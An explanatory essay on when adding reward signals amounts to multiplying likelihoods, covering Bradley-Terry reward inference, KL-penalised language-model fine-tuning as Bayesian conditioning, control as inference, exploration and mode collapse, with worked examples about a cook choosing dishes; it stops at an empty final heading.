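# Treating rewards as likelihoods when combining feedback from many sources

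## Rewards, likelihoods and the two things one can infer

In reinforcement learning, a computer program improves by trying things and receiving a score for each. A reward function produces the score by assigning a number to every action, sequence of actions (a trajectory) or text, with higher numbers meaning better. The program's policy is a probability distribution over what it might do. A language model's policy is a distribution over the answers it might write to a prompt, and training moves probability towards the answers with high rewards. Some reward functions are a few lines of code, such as a check that a sum is correct. Nobody knows how to write code like that to score the quality of an essay, so engineers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to judgments made by people or other AI systems.

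An engineer often has several scores, such as a model of what raters like, a test of correctness and a penalty for length, and the easiest way to combine them is to add them. If we treat an exponentiated reward as a likelihood, the quantity Bayes' rule uses to weigh evidence, then adding two rewards amounts to multiplying two likelihoods. Whether this interpretation is valid depends on where the scores came from, and we can't tell that from the sum alone.

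### Inferring what somebody wants

Bayes' rule is a recipe for changing one's mind. Start with a prior probability for each hypothesis. Multiply it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed evidence if that hypothesis were true. Then rescale the results so that they add up to one:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the rescaling is not written out. The likelihoods need not add up to one, because each is calculated under a different hypothesis.

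Suppose a cook has invited a new neighbour to dinner and does not know whether he likes spicy food. She has two hypotheses about his reward function. On the "hot" hypothesis, he gives curry 3 points, pasta 2 and soup 0. On the "mild" hypothesis, he gives curry 0, pasta 2 and soup 1. She thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely. Then she sees him order curry in a café that serves curry and soup.

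To learn from this she needs the probability of his order under each hypothesis. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the log-odds of preferring one item to another equal the difference of their rewards:

p(curry over soup, given R) = exp(R(curry)) / (exp(R(curry)) + exp(R(soup)))

This comes to 95% if he likes hot food and 27% if he likes mild food, so her belief that he likes hot food rises from 50% to 78%.

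The unknown in this calculation is the reward function R, and the likelihood is p(feedback given R). Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) generalise this approach in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat many kinds of human behaviour, from comparing two robot movements to switching the robot off, as roughly rational choices from a set of options, and use Bayes' rule to infer R.

The denominator in the formula sums over everything the neighbour could have ordered, and it changes with R. If the cook dropped it and used exp(R(curry)) alone, the hypothesis that the neighbour gives every dish 10 points would score highest, even though it predicts his order no better than chance. An exponentiated reward on its own is therefore not the likelihood of a person's choice.

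A week later he orders curry over soup again. She can multiply the two likelihoods if the orders are conditionally independent, meaning that once she knows his tastes, knowing the first order doesn't help her predict the second. Her belief in the hot hypothesis then rises to 93%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise writes the likelihood of a whole dataset as a product with one factor for each label. But if the second "order" was only his brother telling her about the first, multiplying would count the same order twice, and her belief should stay at 78%.

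### Inferring what to do

Now suppose the cook takes the hot scores as settled and has to choose a dish. She can treat this choice as an inference too. She imagines an event, "dinner is a success", whose probability given each dish y is proportional to exp(r(y)/β), and asks which dish she probably cooked, given that dinner succeeded. The unknown is now the output y. A smaller temperature β makes a given difference in reward count for more.

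Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the training of language models this way. The prior is the reference policy, the model as it was before reward training, and the posterior is

target(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The same target distribution maximizes a common training objective, the expected reward minus a penalty for the model's KL divergence from the reference policy. KL divergence measures how far one distribution p is from another, q, as the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over outputs y drawn from p. It is zero when the two are the same, and it is not symmetric. Suppose one cook always makes pasta and another picks evenly among pasta and two other dishes. The first cook's divergence from the second is log 3, about 1.1. The second cook's divergence from the first is infinite, because the second sometimes makes dishes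 that the first never makes.

Taste is not the cook's only concern. She also scores the dishes for ease: curry 0, pasta 2, soup 3. If she treats "it tasted good" and "it was no trouble" as two events, independent once the dish is fixed, the probability that both happen is a product, and

exp(r₁) × exp(r₂) = exp(r₁ + r₂)

So adding rewards is the same as multiplying likelihoods. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, uses the same identity across time. He imagines an event for each step, that the step was optimal, and sets its probability to the exponential of that step's reward. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exponential of the total reward.

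Multiplying a reward r by a weight w raises its likelihood to the power w, since exp(w × r) is exp(r) raised to the power w. Giving ease a weight of 2 is the same as counting its evidence twice, as if it came from two independent sources. Dividing every reward by β raises their combined likelihood to the power 1/β.

In a mixture, the cook would instead toss a coin and follow only the taste score on heads and only the ease score on tails. The table assumes that she starts with no habit in favour of any dish and that β is 1.

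| Dish | Taste | Ease | Sum | Probability if she adds the scores | Probability if she tosses the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 3 | 0 | 3 | 21% | 37% |
| Pasta | 2 | 2 | 4 | 58% | 26% |
| Soup | 0 | 3 | 3 | 21% | 37% |

Adding the scores favours the dish that does fairly well on both counts, while flipping a coin to choose which score to use favours the two dishes that each do very well on one. In the literature on combining opinions, these methods are called the logarithmic pool and the linear pool, respectively. The prior also matters. If the cook makes soup eight nights in ten and splits the rest evenly among the other dishes, the same summed scores give soup a probability of 68% and pasta only 23%.

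### Shifts, scales and rankings

If the cook adds 10 points to the taste of every dish, each exponentiated reward is multiplied by exp(10). Rescaling removes this common factor, so the probabilities in the table don't change. Levine's construction requires exp(r) to be a probability, which means r cannot exceed zero. We can therefore meet this requirement by subtracting the highest reward from all the rewards, without changing the probabilities.

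Rescaling is another matter. If she doubles both scores, pasta goes from 58% to 79%. If she halves both, it falls to 45%. If she doubles only ease, pasta and soup tie at 49% and curry all but disappears. The effect grows quickly at low temperatures. With β at 0.1, a gap of a single point becomes odds of about 22,000 to one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) draws the practical lesson that errors which look minor in a learned reward can become large once a policy optimises against it. (Its β multiplies the reward instead of dividing it, so there a large β is the dangerous one. Notation in this literature varies, and it is worth checking.)

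Comparisons between items also cannot reveal a constant added to every reward, because the Bradley-Terry formula contains only differences of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that pairwise data can therefore identify only those differences. The constant can also differ between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding any function of the prompt to a reward changes neither the preferences that the model predicts nor the optimal policy. So a score of 7 on one prompt and 5 on another may not be comparable. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly warns that if raters compare items within two domains but never across them, the data give no basis for comparing the learned scores across the domains.

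Comparisons reveal the scale of rewards only if people sometimes make mistakes. If the neighbour picks curry over soup 95% of the time, the log-odds imply a gap of about 3 points. If he picks it 73% of the time, the gap is about 1. If he always picks it, the cook learns that he prefers curry but not by how much. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved more generally, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that with unlimited data, noisy Bradley-Terry comparisons reveal the sizes of reward differences, while noiseless ones reveal only an ordering. They stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

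A ranking alone does not determine a likelihood, so anyone who turns one into numbers is choosing a likelihood, even if they don't mean to. Ranking curry over pasta over soup is consistent with taste scores of 3, 2 and 0, but also with 3, 0.1 and 0. Adding the ease scores gives pasta 58% in the first case and 17% in the second.

Even noisy comparisons measure the reward gap between two responses only relative to the rater's inconsistency. If two groups have the same tastes but one is careful and the other distracted, the careful group's reward model will have larger gaps. At the same β, a policy trained on that model will move further from the reference than one trained on the distracted group's model.

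### Whether the result is a belief

Statisticians face a version of this problem with a loss, where higher is worse, in place of a reward. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013) proposed multiplying the prior by exp(−loss) when one has a loss but no credible model of how the data arose. Their main requirement, coherence, is that updating on two observations in turn must give the same answer as updating once on the sum of their losses. They showed that the penalty for moving away from the prior must then be KL divergence. They regard the result as a legitimate statement of belief, though they concede that someone has to calibrate the loss against the prior.

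In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) disagree that the result is always a belief. They prove that the update is ordinary Bayesian conditioning only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that does not depend on the hypothesis. Otherwise they call the result a "decision posterior", a randomised rule for choosing that is optimal for someone who wants a low loss and is penalised for departing from a default. A probability model fixes the scale of the loss. If a hypothesis gives the curry order a probability of 95%, its log-likelihood is log 0.95, and nobody is free to double it. When the loss is chosen instead, its multiplier must also be chosen and justified.

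McAlinn and Takanashi's label seems to fit the cook's choice of dish better. As long as her rewards have an upper limit, she can invent a success event with the right probabilities, which makes the calculation formally Bayesian. But she never observes that event, so no run of good and bad dinners could show that her scale was wrong. She could, however, test her guess that the neighbour orders curry 95% of the time by counting his orders over enough visits to the café.

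### Four questions for every case

Four questions help separate cases where adding rewards has a sound basis from cases where it is only convenient. What unknown is being inferred? Are the sources independent given that unknown? What do the reward scales mean? Does training reach the target distribution?

The unknown should be stated first, since people easily confuse the two inferences. They do so partly because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard recipe for training chatbots on human preferences, first infers a reward function from comparisons and then uses it to decide which texts to produce. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) applies Bayes' rule to the parameters of the reward model, with a Bradley-Terry likelihood, and credits the Bayesian perspective to Korbak and colleagues, whose posterior is over texts. Both calculations are correct,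 but an assumption that supports one of them, such as the independence of two raters' labels, does not support the other.

Independence justifies the multiplication. If we wrongly assume it, as in the brother's story, the resulting belief is too strong. The assumption is harder to test for an imagined success event, because there are no joint records of tasty and easy dinners. In that case, independence is part of the designer's definition of success.

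*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a typical problem with scales. Its training combines verdicts of 0 or 1 on a list of criteria with the continuous output of a reward model, and in a plain sum the signal with the wider range would dominate. To prevent this, the method samples many answers from the model before reward training begins and uses the statistics of those samples to put every reward on a common scale, which then stays fixed. This does not establish that the two signals are equally good evidence, which is what equal scales would mean if the rewards were treated as likelihoods.

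Whether training reaches the target depends on the algorithm. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced in 2024, samples a group of answers to each question and scores each answer by its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive scores more probable and answers with negative scores less probable.

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation discards part of the information that a likelihood would carry. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that in a group of two the better answer scores +1 and the worse −1, however small the gap between their rewards. Doubling every reward leaves these scores unchanged, but when the reward is a sum of several rewards, doubling just one of them can still change the scores. They also find that GRPO's penalty in effect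 measures KL divergence in the opposite direction from usual, so training does not settle on the usual target, which is the reference policy times an exponentiated reward. Removing the division and correcting the penalty restores this target.

Some training runs drop the penalty, as *AgentMath* (2025) does to encourage exploration. The reference policy is then only a starting point and no longer a prior. Korbak and colleagues show that fully optimising the reward alone puts all the probability on the texts with the highest reward, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

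## Choosing actions by conditioning on success

The cook made a single decision and knew in advance how each dish would score. A robot crossing a room makes many decisions in a row, and its wheels sometimes slip. The robot's situation at each moment is its state, and the probabilities of reaching each next state after an action are the dynamics. Control as inference extends the cook's method to such problems. We suppose that the whole journey went well and ask which actions the robot probably took.

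### From costs to probabilities

Control engineers usually count costs, but a cost is only a reward with its sign reversed. Rudolf Kalman, who devised the standard filter for tracking a moving system from noisy measurements, discovered that the equations for steering a linear system match the equations for estimating its state. In 2008 Todorov, in *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, extended the match to a class of non-linear systems, using the relationship

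p(future measurements | state) ∝ exp(−lowest expected future cost from that state)

In one version, each state produces a measurement of 0 or 1. The state's cost is the negative log of the probability of a 0, and Todorov assumes that every measurement was 0. The controller sets the probabilities of the next state directly, which adds a cost equal to the KL divergence between those probabilities and the ones the system would have without control. Todorov acknowledges that only some control problems have this form.

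Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, study the same class of problems but write the cost of a whole trajectory as one KL divergence. The best distribution over trajectories is then

best(trajectory) ∝ uncontrolled(trajectory) × exp(−total state cost)

This has the same form as the target distribution in the previous section, with the uncontrolled system as the prior. Toussaint's *Robot Trajectory Optimization using Approximate Inference* uses a probabilistic model whose maximum-likelihood trajectory is also the optimal one. Brian Ziebart's version attaches the factor exp(r) to each state and action, without an imagined measurement.

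### Working backwards from the end

Levine's tutorial brings these strands together in what has become the standard form. There the imagined success event for each step t is an optimality variable Oₜ, with probability

p(Oₜ = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

Here s is the state and a is the action. As before, no reward may exceed zero. Subtracting the highest possible reward from the reward at every step ensures this, but it penalises longer trajectories unless all trajectories have the same number of steps. The alternative is to treat exp(r) as an unnormalised potential, a positive weight that need not be a probability. Levine points out that this leads to the same calculations, because they only use the case Oₜ = 1.

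Suppose every action is equally likely before we condition on anything. Bayes' rule then gives

p(trajectory | success at every step) ∝ p(trajectory under the dynamics) × exp(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

If the dynamics are deterministic, every feasible trajectory has the same first factor, so the one with the highest total reward is the most probable.

Listing all the trajectories is hopeless, since ten actions over twenty steps already give 10²⁰ of them. Instead, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. Define the message mₜ(s, a) as the probability that every step from t onwards succeeds, given that the robot is in state s and takes action a. At the last step this is exp(r(s, a)). At earlier steps it is

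mₜ(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × mₜ₊₁(s′)

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, and mₜ₊₁(s′) is the average of the messages for the actions available there. The policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to its message.

Suppose the cook must shop before she cooks. Going to the market has a reward of −1 and going to the corner shop 0. With ingredients from the market she can make curry (reward 0) or soup (−2), and from the corner shop pasta (−1) or soup (−2). At the market the two final messages are 1 and 0.14, which average 0.57, and multiplying by exp(−1) for the journey gives 0.21. At the corner shop they are 0.37 and 0.14, which average 0.25, and multiplying by exp(0) for the journey leaves 0.25. So she goes to the corner shop with probability 0.25/(0.25 + 0.21), or about 55%.

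An ordinary planner would call this a tie, because the best plan from either shop has a total of −1. Conditioning prefers the corner shop because its second-best plan is better. Taking logarithms makes the difference clearer. Write Q(s, a) for the log of an action's message and V(s) for the log of a state's. If we leave out a constant for the number of actions, then with deterministic dynamics

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

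Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

These are the soft Bellman equations. The ordinary Bellman equation, the basis of most planning methods, uses the maximum of Q instead of the log of the sum. The two are almost equal when one action is far better than the rest. Levine shows that with deterministic dynamics, the policy from the soft equations maximises expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. This is why the approach is called maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

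### Why conditioning on success favours gambles

When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the equation for Q becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

where E is the average over next states. It averages exponentiated values, so one very good outcome can outweigh a very bad one.

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of −1, and a gamble gives 0 or −10 with equal chance. The gamble's mean reward is −5, so the safe action is better on average. Exact conditioning gives the safe action a weight of exp(−1) = 0.368 and the gamble the average of exp(0) and exp(−10), which is about 0.500. Exact conditioning therefore chooses the gamble 58% of the time.

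This is a correct use of Bayes' rule. The gamble does make the imagined event more likely, since a loss of 10 makes success nearly impossible but a loss of 1 already makes it fairly unlikely. Losing 1,000 would lower the probability of success only slightly more than losing 10. Conditioning also changes our beliefs about the coin. If we know that the robot gambled and succeeded, the probability that it won the toss is 99.995%. Levine describes the resulting policy as one that assumes the agent can influence the dynamics, with a penalty for doing so. That assumption is true in the problems of Todorov and of Kappen and colleagues, because the controller chooses the probabilities of the next state and is penalized for changing them. The risk-seeking behaviour appears when we apply the same calculation to an agent that can choose only its actions.

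Levine's repair is to stop the calculation from changing the dynamics. It uses variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the closest member of a restricted family. Here the family contains only the trajectory distributions that the agent could really produce by choosing a policy π in the true environment. Closeness is the KL divergence from such a distribution to the posterior. The dynamics appear in both distributions and cancel, so minimising the divergence means maximising

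E[sum over steps of r(s, a) − log π(a | s)]

This is again expected reward plus entropy, but it now applies to uncertain outcomes too. The equation for Q becomes r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], which averages the values themselves. The gamble has a weight of exp(−5) = 0.007 and the safe action has a weight of 0.368, so the safe action has a probability of 0.98.

Changing the temperature shows how differently the two methods behave.

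| Temperature | Probability of the safe action, exact conditioning | Probability of the safe action, dynamics held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 60% |
| 1 | 42% | 98% |
| 0.1 | less than 0.01% | more than 99.99% |

With the dynamics fixed, lowering the temperature brings the policy closer to ordinary reward maximisation. With exact conditioning, lowering it makes the agent more reckless, until only the best possible outcome counts. The sensible policy therefore comes from fixing the dynamics, which gives the closest approximation to the exact posterior that the agent can carry out.

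### When the agent doesn't know the odds

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the dynamics and the rewards, but a reinforcement learning agent usually has to learn them. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that the usual construction ignores the agent's uncertainty about both.

Their simplest example amounts to a row of buttons. One always gives 1 point. A mystery button gives either 2 points every time or −2 every time, and the agent thinks these are equally likely. The rest give slightly less than 1. An agent that will press buttons many times should try the mystery button once, because at worst it loses 3 points and at best it gains an extra point on every later press. But the usual construction exponentiates the expected reward, which is 0 for the mystery button. With ten buttons, the agent presses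 it about 4% of the time at a temperature of one, and about 0.5% of the time at a temperature of one third.

O'Donoghue and colleagues compare strategies by their regret, the total reward lost compared with always pressing the best button. The best possible strategy has an average regret of 1.5. Thompson sampling, which draws an environment at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were true, has a regret of 2. With the usual construction, regret grows in proportion to the number of buttons, even at the best temperature.

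Their fix, K-learning, makes the success event depend on an action's true value, which is unknown, and averages over the agent's beliefs about that value. The mystery button's weight becomes the average of exp(2) and exp(−2), or 3.76, compared with 2.72 for the button that gives a reward of 1. With ten buttons, the agent tries the mystery button 13% of the time at a temperature of one and 53% at one third. The average is hard to compute in larger problems, so the practical algorithm instead adds a bonus to each action's expected reward, and the bonus shrinks as the agent tries that action more often. K-learning's regret in the button problem is at most 2.2.

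K-learning averages exponentials, the same operation that made the gamble look attractive. Here the optimism is useful because the agent can reduce its uncertainty by acting. The mystery button's payoff never changes, so after one bad press the agent knows to avoid it, whereas the gamble tosses a new coin every time, so the agent learns nothing from losing.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested the methods on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent falls one row at each step and moves left or right. The only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, and every step to the right carries a small penalty. Soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm based on the soft Bellman equations, needed exponentially more attempts as the grid grew. Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well on large grids, and the same pattern held when the agents used small neural networks.

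A follow-up paper, *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023), replaces the imagined event with a real but unknown fact. It calls a state and action optimal if the best policy for the true environment would reach that state and take that action there. The agent can have an ordinary belief about this fact and revise that belief as it gathers data.

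A chain of states illustrates the difference. At each state the agent can leave with zero reward or take a tiny negative reward to move right, and the last state gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal chance. Soft Q-learning leaves about half the time at every state, so with 20 states it needs on the order of a million attempts to reach the end. Under the new definition, moving right is optimal only if the final reward is +1. An agent that follows this definition keeps moving right once it has started, and it reaches the end after two attempts on average.

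Computing this posterior exactly is usually infeasible, so Tarbouriech and colleagues propose an approximation called VAPOR and prove limits on how fast its regret can grow. On 57 Atari games, a simplified neural-network version needed about two thirds as many game frames as an agent with a fixed entropy bonus to reach that agent's peak performance.

The objection has limits, most of which O'Donoghue and colleagues state. Algorithms from the usual construction can perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck, and they are easy to implement with neural networks. They also accept using the "probabilities" as dummy variables to derive an algorithm. The objection does not apply when the environment is known, as in much robot planning, because there is nothing to explore. It does rule out reading the usual posterior as the agent's belief about which action is best.

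### Exponential or sigmoid

Even an agent that accounts for its uncertainty can go wrong if it treats all uncertainty alike. In *Not all uncertainty is alike*, Piray (2026) studies a problem like choosing among slot machines. Each machine's average payout drifts over time, and each payout is a noisy indication of the current average. Both drift and noise make the agent less certain. Piray proves that the value of exploring a machine never falls when drift increases, because the agent has more to learn, and never rises when noise increases, because the agent learns less from each pull.

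To get a usable strategy, Piray attaches a success event to every future payout and estimates what each machine's current average would be if all those events occurred. The agent pulls the machine with the highest estimate. Piray derives this strategy for two likelihoods, the usual exponential and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−r)), which always lies between zero and one.

With the exponential, averaging over payout noise of variance v turns exp(x) into exp(x) × exp(v/2), where x is the machine's current average. The extra factor is the same for every x, so it cancels when we normalise. The remaining exploration bonus is proportional to the total uncertainty about the machine, whatever caused it. Noise flattens a sigmoid, however, so success is weaker evidence about the machine and the bonus shrinks.

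Piray simulated four machines for 200 pulls, 1,000 times over. The table gives the average regret, with later losses discounted.

| Strategy | Drift and noise both vary between machines | Only noise varies | Only drift varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential likelihood | 164 | 197 | 551 |
| Never exploring | 59 | 85 | 323 |
| Thompson sampling | 57 | 105 | 142 |
| Sigmoid likelihood | 39 | 74 | 103 |

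The exponential version did worse than never exploring. This may be partly because its bonus was too large. In these simulations the bonus was 20 times the variance, and a higher temperature would have made it smaller. But the exponential version could not distinguish drift from noise at any temperature. The sigmoid version relies on several approximations, two of which have no useful analytical error bound. Still, where Piray could compute the optimal strategy, the sigmoid version's regret was statistically indistinguishable from that of the optimal strategy.

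### What kind of event is optimality?

Nobody observes the optimality variable, so no data could test its likelihood, and the designer has to stipulate it. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2013), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, write of "artificial observations", and Levine acknowledges that using the exponential of the reward may at first seem "a peculiar and arbitrary choice".

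The choice of likelihood affects what the agent does. If, in the gambling example, we set the probability of success to 1 + r/10, the safe action succeeds with probability 0.9 and the gamble with probability 0.5. An agent that conditions exactly on success therefore chooses the safe action 64% of the time, without a variational correction. A likelihood that is linear in the reward ranks single gambles by their mean reward.

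Adding rewards would then no longer be equivalent to multiplying likelihoods. Two steps with rewards of 0 and −10 would have a joint success probability of zero, while two steps with rewards of −5 each would have 0.25, although both pairs add up to −10. The sigmoid has the same problem, since rewards of 1 and −1 give a joint probability of 0.20 and two rewards of 0 give 0.25. Only an exponential makes the joint probability depend on the total reward alone. So in control as inference, the equivalence holds because the designer chose an exponential likelihood, and it is not evidence that the rewards belonged in one sum. The designer also assumes that the steps are independent given the trajectory.

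### Where the method is still useful

A stipulated likelihood can still be convenient, because it lets engineers use algorithms built for inference. Kappen and colleagues used one such algorithm on a block-stacking puzzle. An exact method needed about 15 gigabytes of memory to plan for just four blocks on six positions. An approximate inference method found a correct plan in every instance they ran with a set goal, and they then applied it to a puzzle with 40 blocks. Piray's problem also becomes simpler, because the inference version gives each machine its own score, whereas finding the best strategy normally means considering all the machines together. In Todorov's class of problems, the Bellman equation becomes linear after exponentiation, which also helps engineers build a policy for a new task from existing ones.

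Conditioning on success is safest when actions have predictable results. When a language model writes an answer, the result of each action is predictable because the next state is just the text so far plus the word the model has chosen. When the model has to wait for a user's reply or a search result, exact conditioning on success would make a helpful one seem more likely than it is.

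## Fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty as Bayesian conditioning

Every word a language model chooses appears in its answer, so the posterior over answers is a policy that a flexible enough model could follow exactly. This posterior also maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty, as a few lines of algebra show.

### From a penalty to a posterior

Suppose a shop's chatbot can answer a customer in three ways. Before reward training it gives a vague answer with probability 0.70, a decent one with 0.25 and an excellent one with 0.05. The rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

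J(π) = E[r(y)] − β × KL(π, reference)

where the average is over answers y drawn from π. Writing out the KL divergence as an average gives

J(π) = E[r(y) − β log π(y) + β log reference(y)]

Now let Z be the sum of reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. Dividing each of these products by Z turns them into probabilities, and these make up the target distribution. Taking logs and multiplying by β gives

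r(y) + β log reference(y) = β log target(y) + β log Z

The left side appears inside J, so we can replace it with the right side:

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, target)

Z doesn't depend on π, so the only way to raise J is to bring π closer to the target. Dymetman (2026) gives a short proof of this kind in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and notes that it also covers restricted families of policies. If a model can't represent the target, its best available policy is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the target.

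| Answer | Reward | Reference | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Decent | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Excellent | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

At a β of 1, the target has an average reward of 0.81 and a penalty of 0.25, for a net score of 0.56. The untrained chatbot has an average reward of 0.35 and no penalty. A chatbot that always gave the excellent answer would have a reward of 2 but a penalty of log(1/0.05), or 3.00, so its net score of −1.00 would be lower than the untrained chatbot's.

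### What the Bayesian reading adds

Korbak and colleagues use this identity to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Training on reward alone leaves only the highest-scoring texts, a problem they call distribution collapse. Better exploration doesn't prevent it, because a model that had tried every possible text would still collapse. They cite reports of lost fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, story writing, dialogue and code generation. They see reasons to keep the whole distribution even when a user wants only one answer, because it shows how sure the model is and because the single most probable text is often a poor one.

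They then compare methods. Reward maximisation without the penalty degenerates, while some methods that minimise a different divergence from a target, and are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, do about as well as training with the penalty. They conclude that the divergence accounts for the success. This is a good argument that the penalty matters, but the reward matters too, because without it the target is just the reference model.

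A more useful part of the paper, I would say, if a report could say "I", is its separation of modelling from inference.

Modelling means choosing the target, and inference means finding a way to sample from it. If a chatbot must never swear, the target can be the reference multiplied by 0 for texts that contain a swear word and by 1 for all others, so that acceptable texts keep their relative probabilities. When a trained model misbehaves, we can ask whether the target was wrong or training failed to reach it.

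Korbak and colleagues concede that their account is preliminary. Earlier experiments found that average reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference, and the Bayesian reading doesn't explain why. It also gives little help in choosing settings such as β, and it takes the reward model as given, although a reward model is a proxy for what people want and a trained policy can exploit its mistakes.

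### When the target itself has one mode

A mode is a region of high probability, and mode collapse is the loss of all but one or a few of them. Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the model's diversity, but GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that it often can't, because the target is not diverse. Dividing one answer's target probability by another's cancels Z and leaves

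log(target(a) / target(b)) = log(reference(a) / reference(b)) + (r(a) − r(b)) / β

The chatbot starts out five times as likely to give the decent answer as the excellent one. The one-point difference in reward makes the excellent answer more likely once β falls below 1/log 5, about 0.62. Many training runs use a much smaller β. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as common, and at that value a difference of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³. The target then has a single mode in practice, even if the second-best answer is nearly as good.

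Equal rewards cause a different problem. Graders of maths problems usually give 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest, so the reward term disappears when we compare two correct answers. If one correct solution is a thousand times as likely as another under the reference model, it is also a thousand times as likely under the target, whatever the value of β.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce either a 1 or a 2, with a reward of 1 for either. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it already preferred before training. The target distribution can explain a strong preference for 1, but it never reverses the order of two equally rewarded answers, so any run that ended up producing only 2 must have failed to reach the target.

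Their remedy changes the target. It picks a threshold for a good answer, takes the good answer with the highest reference probability as an anchor, and raises the rewards of the other good answers until all have equal target probability. If the chatbot's threshold is 1 and β is 1, the decent answer keeps its reward of 1 and the excellent answer gets 1 + log 5, or 2.61. With this change, many runs on the number task produced 1s and 2s almost equally often. In a test on open-ended chat, the method also beat GRPO on a reward model not used in training and on most measures of diversity. However, differences in quality above the threshold no longer count. The new reward also contains the reference probability, so it is hard to read as independent evidence about the answer and is closer to a way of cancelling the prior.

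People often blame mode collapse on the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL, KL(π, target), has a reputation for seeking out one mode, and forward KL, KL(target, π), for covering them all. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this applies when the model is too inflexible to match the target, since both divergences are zero at an exact match. They also show that penalising KL(reference, π) instead of KL(π, reference) produces a different target:

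target(y) = β × reference(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. This formula contains no exponential, so adding two rewards under this penalty no longer multiplies two likelihoods.

### When the model cannot reach the target

For right-or-wrong rewards, the Bayesian reading is unusually literal because "the answer is correct" is a real event that a checker can observe. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the target approaches the filtered model, which is the reference conditioned on giving a correct answer. Of all the policies that are always correct, this is the closest to the reference. Maximizing reward alone would not guarantee this policy, because a model that always repeats one correct answer scores just as well.

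The same analysis shows how β determines the target's success rate. If the reference is correct with probability A, the odds that the target is correct are A/(1 − A) × exp(1/β). To reach 90%, a model that starts at 10% needs a β of about 0.23, and one that starts at 50% needs twice that. Using the same β for both models therefore sets different target success rates for them.

Real models may be unable to represent the filtered model, and minimizing reverse KL can then concentrate their probability on only some of the correct outputs. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct if the first and last digits match. The policy's choice of last digit depends only on the middle one, so it can't reliably copy the first. But it can learn to repeat a digit three times. At a β of 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222.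 At 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about 49% to the six correct sequences whose middle digit differs from the other two.

Within the same limited family, the policy that minimises forward KL from the filtered model stays much more diverse, but it is correct only about 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference and nearly 100% for the collapsed policy. The collapsed policy is the sensible choice for a user who needs one correct answer, while the diverse one is better for someone who wants to explore many kinds of solution and can check them.

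A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Dymetman gave the policy both earlier digits as input, it could represent the filtered model exactly, but gradient ascent from the reference still collapsed when β was small. Dymetman presents the general mechanism as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. It fits the common observation that models trained this way get better at solving a problem in one attempt but worse at solving it at least once in many attempts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this a central paradox of this kind of training.

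Several groups have tried to train models towards a broader distribution. Minimizing forward KL requires samples from the target distribution, which are hard to get, so *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) builds a small target within each group of sampled answers and trains the model's relative probabilities to match it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes the ideal policy proportional to the reward itself. Since the policy is no longer proportional to an exponential of the reward, adding rewards is no longer equivalent to multiplying likelihoods.

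### Weak penalties and no penalty

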